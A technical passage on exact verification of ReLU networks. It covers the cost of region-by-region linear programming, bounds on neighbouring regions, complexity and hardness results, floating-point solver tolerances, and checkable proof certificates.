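The time needed to check every region is the number of regions times the number of linear programs (LPs) we solve in each times the time one LP takes. The running example has ten regions, each with four flip LPs and one output LP, for a total of 50. One of the networks that Gaines and Bi enumerated has 5 inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons. It has about 5.03 million regions, so a plain search solves about 320 million flip LPs.

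### The time for one program

A linear program on one region has d variables, one for each input, and about n inequalities from the n hidden neurons. Bounding the inputs with a box adds 2d more inequalities. An ACAS Xu network therefore gives 5 variables and about 310 inequalities, which is tiny for a linear program. The image network from earlier has 784 inputs and 300 neurons, so the neurons' inequalities alone have up to 235,200 coefficients.

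Gaines and Bi solved their programs with Gurobi on 32 processors, and none of their searches took more than twelve hours. For the network with 5.03 million regions, that is at most about 4 milliseconds of processor time per flip LP, including the rest of the search.

The theory is also favorable. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in polynomial time, meaning the time grows at most like a fixed power of the program's size. The size includes L, the number of bits needed to write all the coefficients. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls such a bound weakly polynomial, because longer numbers can increase the number of operations as well as the work for each one. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. Nobody knew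 whether linear programming had such an algorithm until November 24, 2026, when OpenAI published one, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

The distinction hardly matters for neural networks. A trained network stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 32. If we keep a variable for every neuron, the weights are the coefficients of the program, so L is at most a constant times the number of coefficients. A bound that is polynomial in L is therefore also polynomial in the size of the network.

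OpenAI's other result from the same day concerns the simplex method's walk along the edges of the feasible polyhedron. The diameter of a polyhedron is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. If the diameter is huge, the simplex method may need a huge number of steps, however well it chooses its edges. In the early days of the subject, Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most the number of facets minus the dimension. (The region of 1111 has four edges in two dimensions, so this limit is 2, which is also its diameter.) Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeds Hirsch's limit by only 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the diameter is always at most some polynomial in the number of facets and the dimension. OpenAI proved this conjecture false, with a proof checked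 in Lean.

Therefore, no simplex method that visits only corners of the original polyhedron can run in polynomial time on every linear program. But the polyhedra in OpenAI's construction are far larger than any a verifier handles. Huiberts quotes an AI model's figure of 10^(10^19) for the dimension of the smallest one. With few inputs, the diameter cannot be large anyway. A theorem by David Larman limits it to 2^(d−3) times the number of facets for d ≥ 3, so with 5 inputs and 310 inequalities it is at most 1,240.

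Practical solvers also shift the inequalities slightly to avoid getting stuck, so they don't stay on the original polyhedron. Huiberts and coauthors had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

### How many neighbors a region has

A plain search solves one flip LP per neuron in every region, although most neurons have no facet there. Gaines and Bi state a theorem bounding how many do. In a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbors on average, whatever the width and depth. The theorem concerns the whole input space and assumes that each facet belongs to a single neuron and that at most d switching surfaces meet at any point. Both conditions hold for all weights except a set of measure zero.

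The proof counts regions and facets while adding neurons one at a time, finishing with those in the last layer. Let R be the number of regions and F the number of facets. Two regions share each facet, so the average number of neighbors is 2F/R, and we have to show F ≤ d·R.

A new neuron's surface consists of P flat pieces, one in each region it passes through. Each piece cuts its region in two, so R grows by P. The pieces are new facets, and the surface also cuts Q old facets in two, so F grows by P + Q. If Q is at most (d − 1)·P, then F grows by at most d·P and the inequality still holds.

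When we add neuron 4 to the other three neurons of the running example, neuron 4's surface has three pieces and cuts two old edges. The number of regions rises from 7 to 10 and the number of edges from 9 to 14. Each region then has 28/10 = 2.8 neighbors on average, below the limit of 4.

With two inputs, Q ≤ P always holds, because each piece is a segment with at most two ends and each crossing point is an end of two segments. For more inputs, Gaines and Bi apply the theorem to the surface itself, which has one dimension fewer. This works if the surface is flat, as it is in networks with one hidden layer. Fukuda and colleagues had proved the bound for those networks in 1991. It doesn't work for every bent surface, and with three or more inputs the theorem is false for some deep networks.

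Here is a counterexample with three inputs between 0 and 10:

- In the first layer, 27 neurons switch at x1 = 1, …, 9 and at the same values of x2 and x3, which cuts the box into 1,000 unit cubes. Three more neurons are always on and pass the inputs along.
- Let f be the zigzag function with f(0) = 1, f(1) = −1, f(2) = 1 and so on, linear in between. The second layer can compute it from the first layer's outputs.
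- The second layer has nine neurons. Each computes f(x1) + f(x2) + f(x3) − c, with nine different values of c between −1/2 and 1/2.

Inside each cube, the sum of the three zigzags is linear, and each second-layer neuron cuts the cube along a hexagon that meets all six faces. These hexagons divide the cube into ten slices, and a slice between two hexagons has eight facets. In total there are 10,000 regions and 36,000 shared facets, so a region has 7.2 neighbors on average, compared with 2d = 6. Q is almost 3P because each hexagon has six edges and most edges belong to two hexagons.

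Small changes to the weights don't alter these counts, so the example isn't one of the coincidences that the theorem excludes. The example uses a box, but a larger version also violates the bound on the whole space if f falls steeply outside the box.

The bound still describes the networks that Gaines and Bi trained. They fitted networks of several sizes to synthetic clustering problems and listed all the regions. The average stayed below 2d every time. These are the results for 5 inputs and layers of 16 neurons:

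| Hidden layers | Neurons | Neighbors per region | Share of flip LPs answered yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 9.02 | 56% |
| 2 | 32 | 9.61 | 30% |
| 3 | 48 | 9.78 | 20% |
| 4 | 64 | 9.80 | 15% |

As the number of neurons rises, the number of neighbors levels off just below 10, so a growing share of the flip LPs are solved for neurons that have no facet. With 300 neurons and 10 neighbors, that share would be about 97%.

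Most feasible flips lead to regions the search has already found. A complete search discovers each region only once, so each region it visits yields one new region on average. In the network with 64 neurons, the search therefore solves an average of 64 flip LPs for each new region.

Individual regions can differ from these averages. If the first layer has at least d neurons, every region has at least d neighbors. The only upper limit on a region's neighbors is the number of neurons in the network. Gaines and Bi found that, in networks trained on housing prices and on two sets of images, regions containing training data tend to have more than 2d neighbors. A search around a real input may therefore meet regions with more neighbors than the averages suggest.

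### Solving fewer and smaller programs

Two regions share each facet, which gives us the easiest way to solve fewer LPs. Once we have crossed a facet from one side, we know that the same neuron is flippable on the other side and can skip that test. This removes 14 of the 40 flip LPs in the running example, but only about 8% in the network with 64 neurons, because it skips none of the tests that find a neuron is not flippable.

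Vincent and Schwager's bounding-box screening finds neurons that can't have a facet on a region. It uses two linear programs per input to find the region's box, then applies interval arithmetic to the box. For the region of 1111, the box is 1/2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 1/4 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. On this box x1 + x2 is at least 3/4, so we can drop neuron 1 immediately.

The box isn't worth computing in so small an example, because it takes four programs and saves only one. It helps more when a network has many neurons and few inputs. Take a region with 10 neighbors in a network with 64 neurons and 5 inputs. If screening removes 90% of the redundant inequalities, the most that Vincent and Schwager saw, the region would need 10 programs for the box and about 15 flip LPs, instead of 64 flip LPs. With 784 inputs and 300 neurons, the box alone would take 1,568 programs, about five times as many as the flip LPs it is meant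 to replace.

Kenneth Clarkson published a method in 1994 that makes the programs smaller. It keeps a list of the inequalities already known to have a facet and tests each remaining inequality against this list only:

1. Minimize g_i subject to the listed inequalities and the input set.
2. If the minimum is at least 0, the listed inequalities already imply inequality i, so it is redundant.
3. Otherwise, draw a line from a point p inside the region to the point q where the minimum occurs. The first switching surface on this line contains a facet, so add its inequality to the list. If it isn't inequality i, test i again.

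For the region of 1111, with p = (0.8, 0.4), the method runs like this:

| Test | Neurons on the list | Minimum | First surface on the line | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neuron 1 | none | −2 | neuron 4 | 4 has a facet |
| neuron 1 | 4 | −3/4 | neuron 3 | 3 has a facet |
| neuron 1 | 3, 4 | 3/4 | | 1 is redundant |
| neuron 2 | 3, 4 | −1/2 | neuron 2 | 2 has a facet |

(We can't use the usual point (0.8, 0.5) here. The line from there to (−1, −1) runs exactly into the corner (1/2, 1/4), where the surfaces of neurons 3 and 4 tie for first.)

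Each test settles one neuron, so the method still solves n linear programs, but each program contains only the inequalities on the list. With 64 neurons and a region with 10 facets, each program has at most 10 inequalities from neurons instead of 63. Finding the first surface on a line takes two evaluations of each neuron's function, which is much less work than solving a linear program.

We can also draw lines from p in random directions before solving any programs. If a line reaches a switching surface before it leaves the input set, the first surface it reaches contains a facet. Random lines easily miss small facets and cannot prove that a neuron has none, so we still need linear programs for the neurons whose surfaces no line reaches first.

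We can also save time by reusing work between programs, which is known as a warm start. The flip LPs of one region have nearly the same constraints, so the optimal corner of one is a good place to start the next. The constraints become exactly the same if we keep neuron i's own inequality while minimizing g_i. The old corner then stays feasible, and the simplex method can continue from it with the new objective. A positive minimum rules out a facet, as before. A minimum of 0 means only that the surface touches the region, which in a network without coincidences implies a facet. But we now have to distinguish a minimum of 0 from a small positive one, while the ordinary flip LP often gives a clearly negative minimum.

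### Using many processors

The flip LPs of a region are independent of each other and of those for other regions, so a search can spread them over many processors. Gaines and Bi estimate that in their largest synthetic networks, the two regions farthest apart are about 71 crossings from each other. A breadth-first search therefore finishes in about 71 rounds or fewer, with an average of about 70,000 regions per round to process in parallel.

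They also prove a limit on this distance that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A straight line crosses each first-layer surface at most once. Between two such crossings it crosses each second-layer surface at most once, and so on through the layers. With ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons, the line makes fewer than (m + 1)^ℓ crossings. For four layers of 16 neurons the limit is about 83,500, far more than the measured distance.

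Vincent and Schwager's 44-hour search of the runway-taxiing model took 1.7 seconds per region, while Hyperlyve, on 64 cores, took 0.3 milliseconds per region on its own taxiing network. Hyperlyve was about 6,000 times as fast, and its 64 cores can explain a factor of at most about 64. The networks, solvers and computers may all have differed.

Both programs ran on the same machine for ACAS Xu. If Vincent and Schwager's program used only one core, the 64 cores could explain the entire 44-fold speedup.

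Parallel computing reduces the time by a constant factor at best. A thousand processors make a search up to a thousand times faster, but adding one input or layer can cancel much of that speedup.

### How many regions there are

For one hidden layer without coincidences, an exact formula gives the number of regions in the whole input space:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n things. The formula follows from the same step as the proof above. The n-th neuron's surface is a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the other n − 1 surfaces cut into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one region, so

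R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Two neurons divide the plane into 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, as in the first layer of the running example. The network of Xu and colleagues, with 20 neurons and two inputs, can have at most 211 regions in the plane, and 91 regions intersect the box they searched.

If the number of neurons n is at most the number of inputs d, every activation pattern occurs and there are 2^n regions. If n is much larger than d, the number of regions grows roughly like n^d/d!, which is polynomial in n for fixed d, but with exponent d.

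With more layers, the number depends on the weights. Gaines and Bi found these averages for layers of 16 neurons:

| Inputs | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 137 | 541 | 1,141 | 2,128 |
| 3 | 697 | 5,628 | 20,000 | 54,900 |
| 4 | 2,517 | 42,243 | 223,000 | 624,000 |
| 5 | 6,885 | 269,000 | 1.78 million | 5.03 million |

(The first column agrees with the formula after rounding. The averages for 3 and 5 inputs are actually 696.80 and 6,884.87, so a few of the searches seem to have missed a region.)

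Each further layer cuts every existing region with at most 16 new hyperplanes, so with 5 inputs it can multiply the number of regions by up to 6,885. Four layers could then produce about 2·10^15 regions. In the trained networks, the second layer multiplied the number by 39, the third by 7 and the fourth by 3. The worst-case formula far overestimates the growth in trained networks, but even modest factors soon produce millions of regions.

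The number of inputs matters more. For the housing data, Gaines and Bi used a single hidden layer of 128 neurons with 8 inputs, which by the formula gives about 1.5 trillion regions. They stopped the search after 8 million, about one in 190,000.

Restricting the query to a small input set is often the only way to limit the number of linear regions to check. A small enough box around almost any input lies in a single region.

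### Why no method avoids the worst case

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses region counting to bound the running time of verification. Its algorithm finds the regions one layer at a time, like that of Xu and colleagues, and then solves the output LPs on each region. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons each, this takes about n^(k·d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. Exact verification therefore takes polynomial time when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed.

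If the number of inputs can grow, verification is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make the problem hard, for any threshold and any input set with an interior. (Strictly, finding a counterexample is NP-hard and proving that none exists is coNP-hard, which is the mirror image.)

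A construction from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. If a, b and c are the values of a clause's three terms (with 1 − x for "not x"), the clause contributes

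2/3·[ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)

to the output. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this gives:

| True terms in the clause | First part | Second part | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The output is a third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With m clauses, the maximum output is therefore m/3 if some assignment satisfies all of them, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A verifier that can decide whether y ≤ m/3 − 1/6 holds on the whole box can therefore solve 3-SAT. The linear program on each region is still easy, but the verifier has to find the right region among exponentially many.

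Carefully built linear programs can make a simplex method take exponentially many steps, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that after small random changes to any linear program, a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. Soltanalian shows in July 2026 that verification can stay hard even when random noise disturbs a network's carefully arranged weights. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on all networks after noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is added to every weight and bias.

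The proof needs a gap between outputs that the noise is unlikely to close. It is NP-hard to tell whether a 3-SAT formula is fully satisfiable or at most 90% of its clauses can be satisfied, even when one of the two is known to be true. The network's largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. With the threshold halfway between these values, the noise must move the output by at least m/60 to change the answer, which happens with probability at most e^(−m/8).

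Noise removes coincidences such as neurons that switch together, so the result shows that the worst-case hardness of verification doesn't depend on them. It doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, because the noise is added to networks that an adversary has chosen.

Counting regions is also hard, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard under all six of their definitions, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. The result is consistent with the exact formula for one hidden layer, which assumes that the weights produce no coincidences, such as parallel surfaces or many surfaces meeting in one place. When coincidences are allowed, the number of regions depends on which ones occur, and working this out is what makes counting hard.

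For deeper networks, Stargalla and colleagues show that even deciding whether a network has more than one region can be NP-hard. This result applies only when regions are defined by the function the network computes, because with activation patterns, a single first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight gives two regions.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't establish how slow the best algorithm has to be. To estimate that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(c·v) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than v, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026)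 gives another refutation, and both come with proofs in Lean.

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues call region enumeration "essentially optimal" for verification under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). They convert the problem of finding a clique, a group of k points in a graph that are all connected to each other, into the problem of verifying a network with k inputs. A much faster way to verify networks with few inputs would therefore also find cliques much faster. ETH used to rule out such a clique algorithm, but nothing now rules it out. The running-time bounds that Stargalla and colleagues derive from ETH for deep networks have the same problem.

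The other hardness results use different assumptions:

| Result | Assumption it needs | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No polynomial-time exact verifier | P ≠ NP | stands |
| No polynomial-time region counter | FP ≠ #P | stands |
| Noise doesn't make verification easy | NP is not in BPP | stands |
| The exponent must depend on the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| Region enumeration is essentially optimal | ETH | unsupported |

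The fourth row also comes from Froese and colleagues. An algorithm whose running time is 2^d times a fixed power of the network's size would be far better than one that takes n^d steps, because d, the number of inputs, would no longer be in the exponent of n. They show that no such algorithm exists, even with an arbitrary function of d in place of 2^d, unless the problem classes FPT and W[1] are equal. ETH implies that these classes are different, so if ETH were false, there would be one less reason to believe they differ, but they would not necessarily be equal.

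Fortnow also points out that the hypothesis can be false while its consequences are true. A faster clique algorithm may still not exist, even though the old argument against one no longer holds. The new 3-SAT algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up other problems. For example, it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would probably also add too many, since the formula needs variables for the bits of intermediate results.

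OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for verifiers in use today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it is a plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the conflict-learning methods that NeuralSAT borrows from existing SAT solvers.

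## How exact the answers are on a real computer

In exact arithmetic, the three linear programs involve no approximation, and we can write their answers down in full. A weight stored in floating point is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and a linear program with fractions as coefficients, over a box, has an optimal corner whose coordinates are also fractions.

Most solvers, however, use double-precision numbers rather than fractions. These carry about 16 significant digits, and the solver rounds after every operation. At a corner where several constraints should hold with equality, rounding usually leaves some of them slightly violated. Solvers therefore count a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most some tolerance.

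### Default tolerances

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default tolerance of 10^−6 for constraints and for the optimality conditions. In mixed-integer programs, Gurobi also counts a variable as an integer if its value is within 10^−5 of an integer. HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality* gives defaults of 10^−7, and *Simplex Controls*, which documents a Python interface to GLPK, also lists 10^−7 for constraints. Users can tighten the constraint tolerance to 10^−9 in Gurobi (*FeasibilityTol*) and to 10^−10 in HiGHS (*List of options*).

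In the simplex method these tolerances are absolute, so they are the same whether a constraint's numbers are in the thousands or the thousandths. Some other methods in HiGHS stop at tolerances relative to the size of the problem's data, which can make a report of "optimal" misleading. HiGHS checks such solutions again and may change "optimal" to "unknown".

Because of the tolerance, a solver may report a problem that is very slightly infeasible as either "feasible" or "infeasible". Gurobi gives the example of the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10^−10. No number satisfies both, but x = 0 satisfies both within tolerance. The result can change with the algorithm or with presolve, a step that simplifies the problem before the algorithm runs.

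### How each query can fail

A network with two nearly identical neurons is enough to show most of the failures. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and

z1 = x, z2 = x − 10^−7, y = h1 + h2.

| Pattern | Inputs | Output y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 < x ≤ 10^−7 | x |
| 11 | 10^−7 < x ≤ 1 | 2x − 10^−7 |
| 01 | none | |

**A solver can report an empty region as feasible.** The pattern 01 requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10^−7, which no x satisfies. But the point x = 5·10^−8 violates each constraint by only 5·10^−8, which is within the default tolerance of all three solvers.

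**A thin region can look empty.** The region of 10 exists but is only 10^−7 wide. The code that calls the solver might exclude it, for instance by requiring z1 ≥ 10^−5 in place of the strict inequality z1 > 0. The solver's tolerance doesn't exclude it, since a tolerance only enlarges the feasible set. But if the tolerance is very tight, the region can still look empty, because rounding errors then count as violations. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility* warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the tolerance is too low.

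**A neuron looks unflippable.** Suppose we search the regions starting from x = −0.5, in region 00. The flip LP for neuron 1 minimizes −x subject to x ≤ 10^−7, and its minimum is −10^−7. The flip LP for neuron 2 minimizes 10^−7 − x subject to x ≤ 0, and its minimum is 10^−7. So in exact arithmetic, neuron 1 is flippable and neuron 2 is not.

But a program can't safely take every negative minimum to mean that a neuron can be flipped. If neuron 2 were an exact copy, the true minimum would be 0, but the solver might return −10^−9. Suppose the program therefore requires a minimum below −10^−6. It then finds no flippable neuron in the actual network, so the queue is empty after one region and the program reports that y ≤ 0.1 on the whole interval, although the true maximum is almost 2.

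The same happens with more inputs. A thin slice can lie between two nearly parallel surfaces, with large regions on both sides, and a search that doesn't enter the slice misses any regions it can reach only through the slice. Gaines and Bi's relaxed flip LP doesn't help here, because its minimum is also −10^−7.

**An output bound can be too low.** The simplex method stops when it finds no variable that can improve the objective at a rate above the optimality tolerance. Suppose that on some region of an image network, y is 5·10^−7 times the sum of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. At the all-black image, every pixel's rate is below Gurobi's tolerance of 10^−6, so a solver could stop there and report a maximum of 0, when the true maximum is about 0.0004. Solvers rescale problems internally and may avoid this error, but their tolerances allow it.

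The constraint tolerance has the opposite effect on a maximum. On the region of 1111 in the running example, the multipliers are 2 for the side x1 ≤ 1 and 1 for neuron 4. If the solver allows a violation of 10^−6 in each of these constraints, it may report 1.000003 instead of 1. An upper bound that is slightly too high is still valid, although it could cause a false alarm.

Mixed-integer programs have a further source of error, because solvers accept values of δ that are only close to integers. The constraint h ≤ u·δ should force an inactive neuron's output h to 0, because its δ is 0. But with a tolerance of 10^−5, the solver also accepts δ = 10^−5 as 0, so if u is 100,000, the neuron can output 1. Tight bounds u keep this error small.

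Errors are often far smaller than the tolerances allow. Soltanalian built 18 networks from logic formulas, each with 72 to 188 ReLUs. Trying every assignment gave each network's exact maximum, and a mixed-integer solver's optimum differed from it by at most 7.11·10^−15. Their weights are moderate in size, such as 1/3 and 1, which is close to the best case for a solver.

### Scaling changes the answer

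We can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing the function the network computes. Its regions stay the same too, but the solver's answers may not. If we do this to both neurons of the example above, z1 becomes 1000x and z2 becomes 1000x − 10^−4:

| | Original weights | Scaled by 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest violation for the pattern 01 | 5·10^−8, looks feasible | 5·10^−5, correctly empty |
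| Flip LP for neuron 1 in 00 | −10^−7, looks unflippable | −10^−4, correctly flippable |

With the scaled weights, the search crosses into the region of 10 and then into 11, where it finds the true maximum. Scaling the weights down would make even clearly separated surfaces look identical.

Gurobi demonstrates how severe this can be on a test problem with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. Multiplying or dividing the columns by random factors changes only the units of the variables, so it can't affect whether a solution exists. With factors up to 10^7, the solver still found the right optimum but warned of a constraint violation of 839,220 in the original units. With factors up to 10^8, it reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded.

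Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Another of Gurobi's examples is a chain of six constraints that each multiply a variable by 10, like a six-layer network with one neuron per layer. If the first variable is 10^−6 below its limit of 0, which the tolerance permits, the last one can reach −1 when it should be at least 0. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

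### Simple precautions

Vincent and Schwager's normalization divides each inequality by the length of its coefficient vector, which turns the tolerance into a distance from the switching surface. This takes little time and makes the result independent of how the neurons are scaled, but the result can still be wrong. In the two-neuron example, the minimum after normalization is −10^−7 whatever the original scale, so the same program would always miss the other side. Solvers may also rescale the rows again. FICO, which makes the Xpress solver, notes that a solution can satisfy the tolerance on the scaled problem but exceed it on the original.

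A proof should include doubtful regions, because leaving out a real region can make the proof wrong, while including an empty one takes extra time and may cause a false alarm. We should therefore treat a neuron as flippable unless the minimum is clearly positive, say above 10^−6. In the example, the search then tries both 10 and 01 from 00. Pattern 01 is empty and harmless, and 10 leads to 11. In a larger network, this rule also includes surfaces that touch a region only at a corner, so the search visits more patterns.

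Requiring a minimum inscribed radius has the opposite effect. If the largest-ball LP finds a radius well above the tolerance, the region almost certainly exists, and we can confirm this by running the network at the center. But discarding regions with a smaller radius can prevent the search from reaching others, as the wrong flip answer did. For example, the region of 10 has a radius of 5·10^−8, and the search can get from 00 to 11 only through it. A radius threshold is therefore reasonable for counting or drawing regions, but a proof has to account for the discarded regions some other way.

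If the solver's answer includes a point, it can be checked with one evaluation of the network at that point, which exposes a false counterexample. For the pattern 01, the solver returns x = 5·10^−8, which has the pattern 10. A mismatch doesn't prove that the region is empty, though, because solvers tend to return corners, where several preactivations are 0 and rounding can change their signs.

None of this confirms that a region is empty, that a neuron can't flip or that a bound holds. Those claims are about all inputs, and checking them requires the multipliers.

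### Safe bounds from approximate multipliers

Neumaier and Shcherbina constructed a simple mixed-integer program on which rounding led major commercial solvers to wrong answers, according to *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017). They also described how to get a guaranteed bound from a solver's approximate solution.

Take the maximum of y on the region of 1111, which is 1. The exact proof gives neuron 4's inequality the multiplier 1. Suppose the solver returns 0.999999 instead. Neuron 4's function can't be negative on the region, so adding a positive multiple of it can't make y smaller:

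y ≤ y + 0.999999·(2·x2 − 1/2) = 2·x1 − 0.000002·x2 − 0.9999995.

With the exact multiplier, x2 would cancel. Here a small remainder is left, but x2 is at least −1, so the remainder adds at most 0.000002. Since x1 is at most 1, the bound is

y ≤ 2 + 0.000002 − 0.9999995 = 1.0000025.

This bound is valid no matter how the solver arrived at 0.999999. A worse multiplier would loosen the bound but not make it false, as long as we replace any negative multiplier with 0. The program also has to control its own rounding error, which it can do by rounding every step upward. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) calls this kind of method "very fast", because it needs only interval arithmetic and no further optimization.

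The method requires finite limits on the variables because the limit on x2 controls the remainder. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) notes that an infinite limit can make the safe bound infinite, and that loose limits weaken it. In the input-space form, an input box provides the limits. If we keep a variable for every neuron, we also need an interval for each one, which interval arithmetic can supply.

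The other two queries can use the same correction. To confirm that a neuron isn't flippable, we compute a safe lower bound for its flip LP and check that it is at least 0. To confirm that a region is empty, we check that the Farkas combination stays negative over the whole box. For the pattern 1010, multipliers of 1 and 0.999999 give

(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.999999·(1/2 − x1 − x2) = 0.000001·(x1 + x2) − 0.4999995 − 0.000001.

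The right-hand side is at most about −0.4999985, so the contradiction holds despite the error. For the pattern 01 in the two-neuron network, the exact combination is only −10^−7, and an error of 10^−6 in a multiplier would invalidate the proof. We would have to keep the region or compute the multipliers more accurately.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver computes with fractions, so it needs no tolerance. GLPK includes one in *glpapi07.c (exact simplex solver)*, which its developers describe as tentative. The fractions get longer as the solver runs, which makes each operation slower. In the input-space form, third-layer inequalities have long coefficients from the start, because multiplying three single-precision weights exactly can produce a 72-bit number. If we keep a variable for every neuron, the coefficients are the original weights.

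Newer solvers use fractions only where they have to. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an exact mode for mixed-integer programs that does much of its work in floating point, using directed rounding to make the results safe. Its floating-point heuristics rarely find a solution that satisfies every constraint exactly. SCIP therefore rounds and fixes the whole-number variables of an approximate solution, then solves the remaining linear program in exact arithmetic. For a ReLU network, this program is the output LP of one region.

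### Proofs that a small program can check

We can also let an ordinary solver find the answer and have a separate program check it. Gokavarapu proposed two such checkers in December 2025, both of which use exact fractions. The first checks Farkas certificates for empty regions, as described earlier. The second checks bounds. To prove y ≤ 1 on the region of 1111, we hand it the multipliers 2 and 1, and it confirms that:

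- no multiplier is negative
- the weighted sum of the inequalities has exactly the coefficients of y
- the resulting constant is no larger than the claimed bound

The second condition has to hold exactly, and a solver's rounded multipliers usually miss it. The safe-bound calculation repairs this if we do it in fractions, because we can assign the remainder to the sides of the box. In the example above, this gives

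y = 1.0000025 − 2·(1 − x1) − 0.000002·(x2 + 1) − 0.999999·(2·x2 − 1/2),

which is an exact identity and therefore a valid certificate for a slightly weaker bound.

Certificates should use the original inequalities, not the normalized ones. Neuron 1's coefficient vector has length √2, so normalizing it gives irrational coefficients, which can't be written exactly as fractions. Instead of normalizing, Gokavarapu multiplies each inequality by a common denominator and divides out common factors, so that every coefficient is a whole number. We can rescale a Farkas certificate freely in the same way. But if we double the multipliers of a bound certificate, we also have to double the claim it proves, from y ≤ 1 to 2y ≤ 2.

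Gokavarapu demonstrates the checkers on worked examples with one or two ReLUs, so the examples establish the method but don't show how it performs on trained networks.

A region search needs a proof that it found every region, as well as a bound on each one. For the running example, a list of the ten patterns, ten bound certificates and one certificate for each of the 12 negative flip tests would be enough. The other 28 tests need no certificates because they lead to neighbors already on the list, which a checker can confirm by computing the neighbors' patterns. If every check passes, no facet leads from a listed region to an unlisted one, so the list is complete.

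Verifiers that split on neurons need a tree of certificates. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such trees to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each split is a branching in the tree, and each leaf contains a Farkas certificate for its linear program. The branch-and-bound proof of y ≤ 1.2 in the running example would have two branchings and three leaves.

Marabou also tightens the neurons' limits thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. It therefore keeps only two lists of multipliers for each variable, one that justifies the current lower limit and one that justifies the current upper limit, and overwrites a list when the corresponding limit changes. Some steps use the ReLU relation. For example, if h can't exceed 5, neither can z. Marabou records these steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts them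 only if they follow one of a few fixed rules.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported that no counterexample exists in 113 of the 180 cases, and these produced 1.46 million leaves:

| Result | |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves whose certificate failed the check | 77 |
| Cases in which every leaf passed | 97 of 113 |
| Extra running time for producing proofs | 5.7% on average |
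| Time to check a proof | 66.5% less than solving, on average |

Marabou's certificates were wrong for about one leaf in 19,000, and one case accounted for many of these failures. Isac and colleagues passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed within 20 seconds per leaf that they contain no counterexample, as Marabou had concluded.

These proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts. Isac and colleagues switched off some bound-tightening components that couldn't yet produce proofs, so the overhead relative to Marabou with them on may be larger than 5.7%. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that proof production still worked with only some of the verifier's features.

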